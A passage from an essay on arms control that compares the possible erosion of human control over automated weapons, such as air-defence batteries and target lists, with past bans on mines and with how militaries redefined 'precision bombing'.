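The bans are also an imperfect guide because even a strong norm of human control would be easier to abandon quietly than the ban on mines. A government that gives up mines can destroy its stock in front of witnesses, and it needs factories and training to reverse the decision. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland only after it had left the treaty. A government that promises more human control over its missile batteries keeps the batteries and changes software settings, drills and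 staffing. A commander may be able to undo much of this by switching to automatic mode, and other states would hardly notice.

Most armies could manage without mines and cluster munitions, and in the 1920s critics of terror bombing had the support of rival services. Human control has fewer supporters within the armed forces, though it has some. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the Air Force, whose pilots had to fly past the batteries, imposed the restriction on firing. Pilots may be a better source of support for human control in air defence than the general public, but they have less reason to worry about a loitering munition or a list of buildings to bomb. A campaign that succeeded with one system might therefore not help with the next.

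Precision bombing is the closest parallel to what could happen to human control. Airmen adopted the word "precision" from their critics and came to measure it by their own procedure. Armed forces could do the same with human control if they require a person to approve every strike and then count the approval as control, however little that person knows. The Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp was already working under such a rule. No government would have to reject human control in public, and most could sincerely say they practise it.
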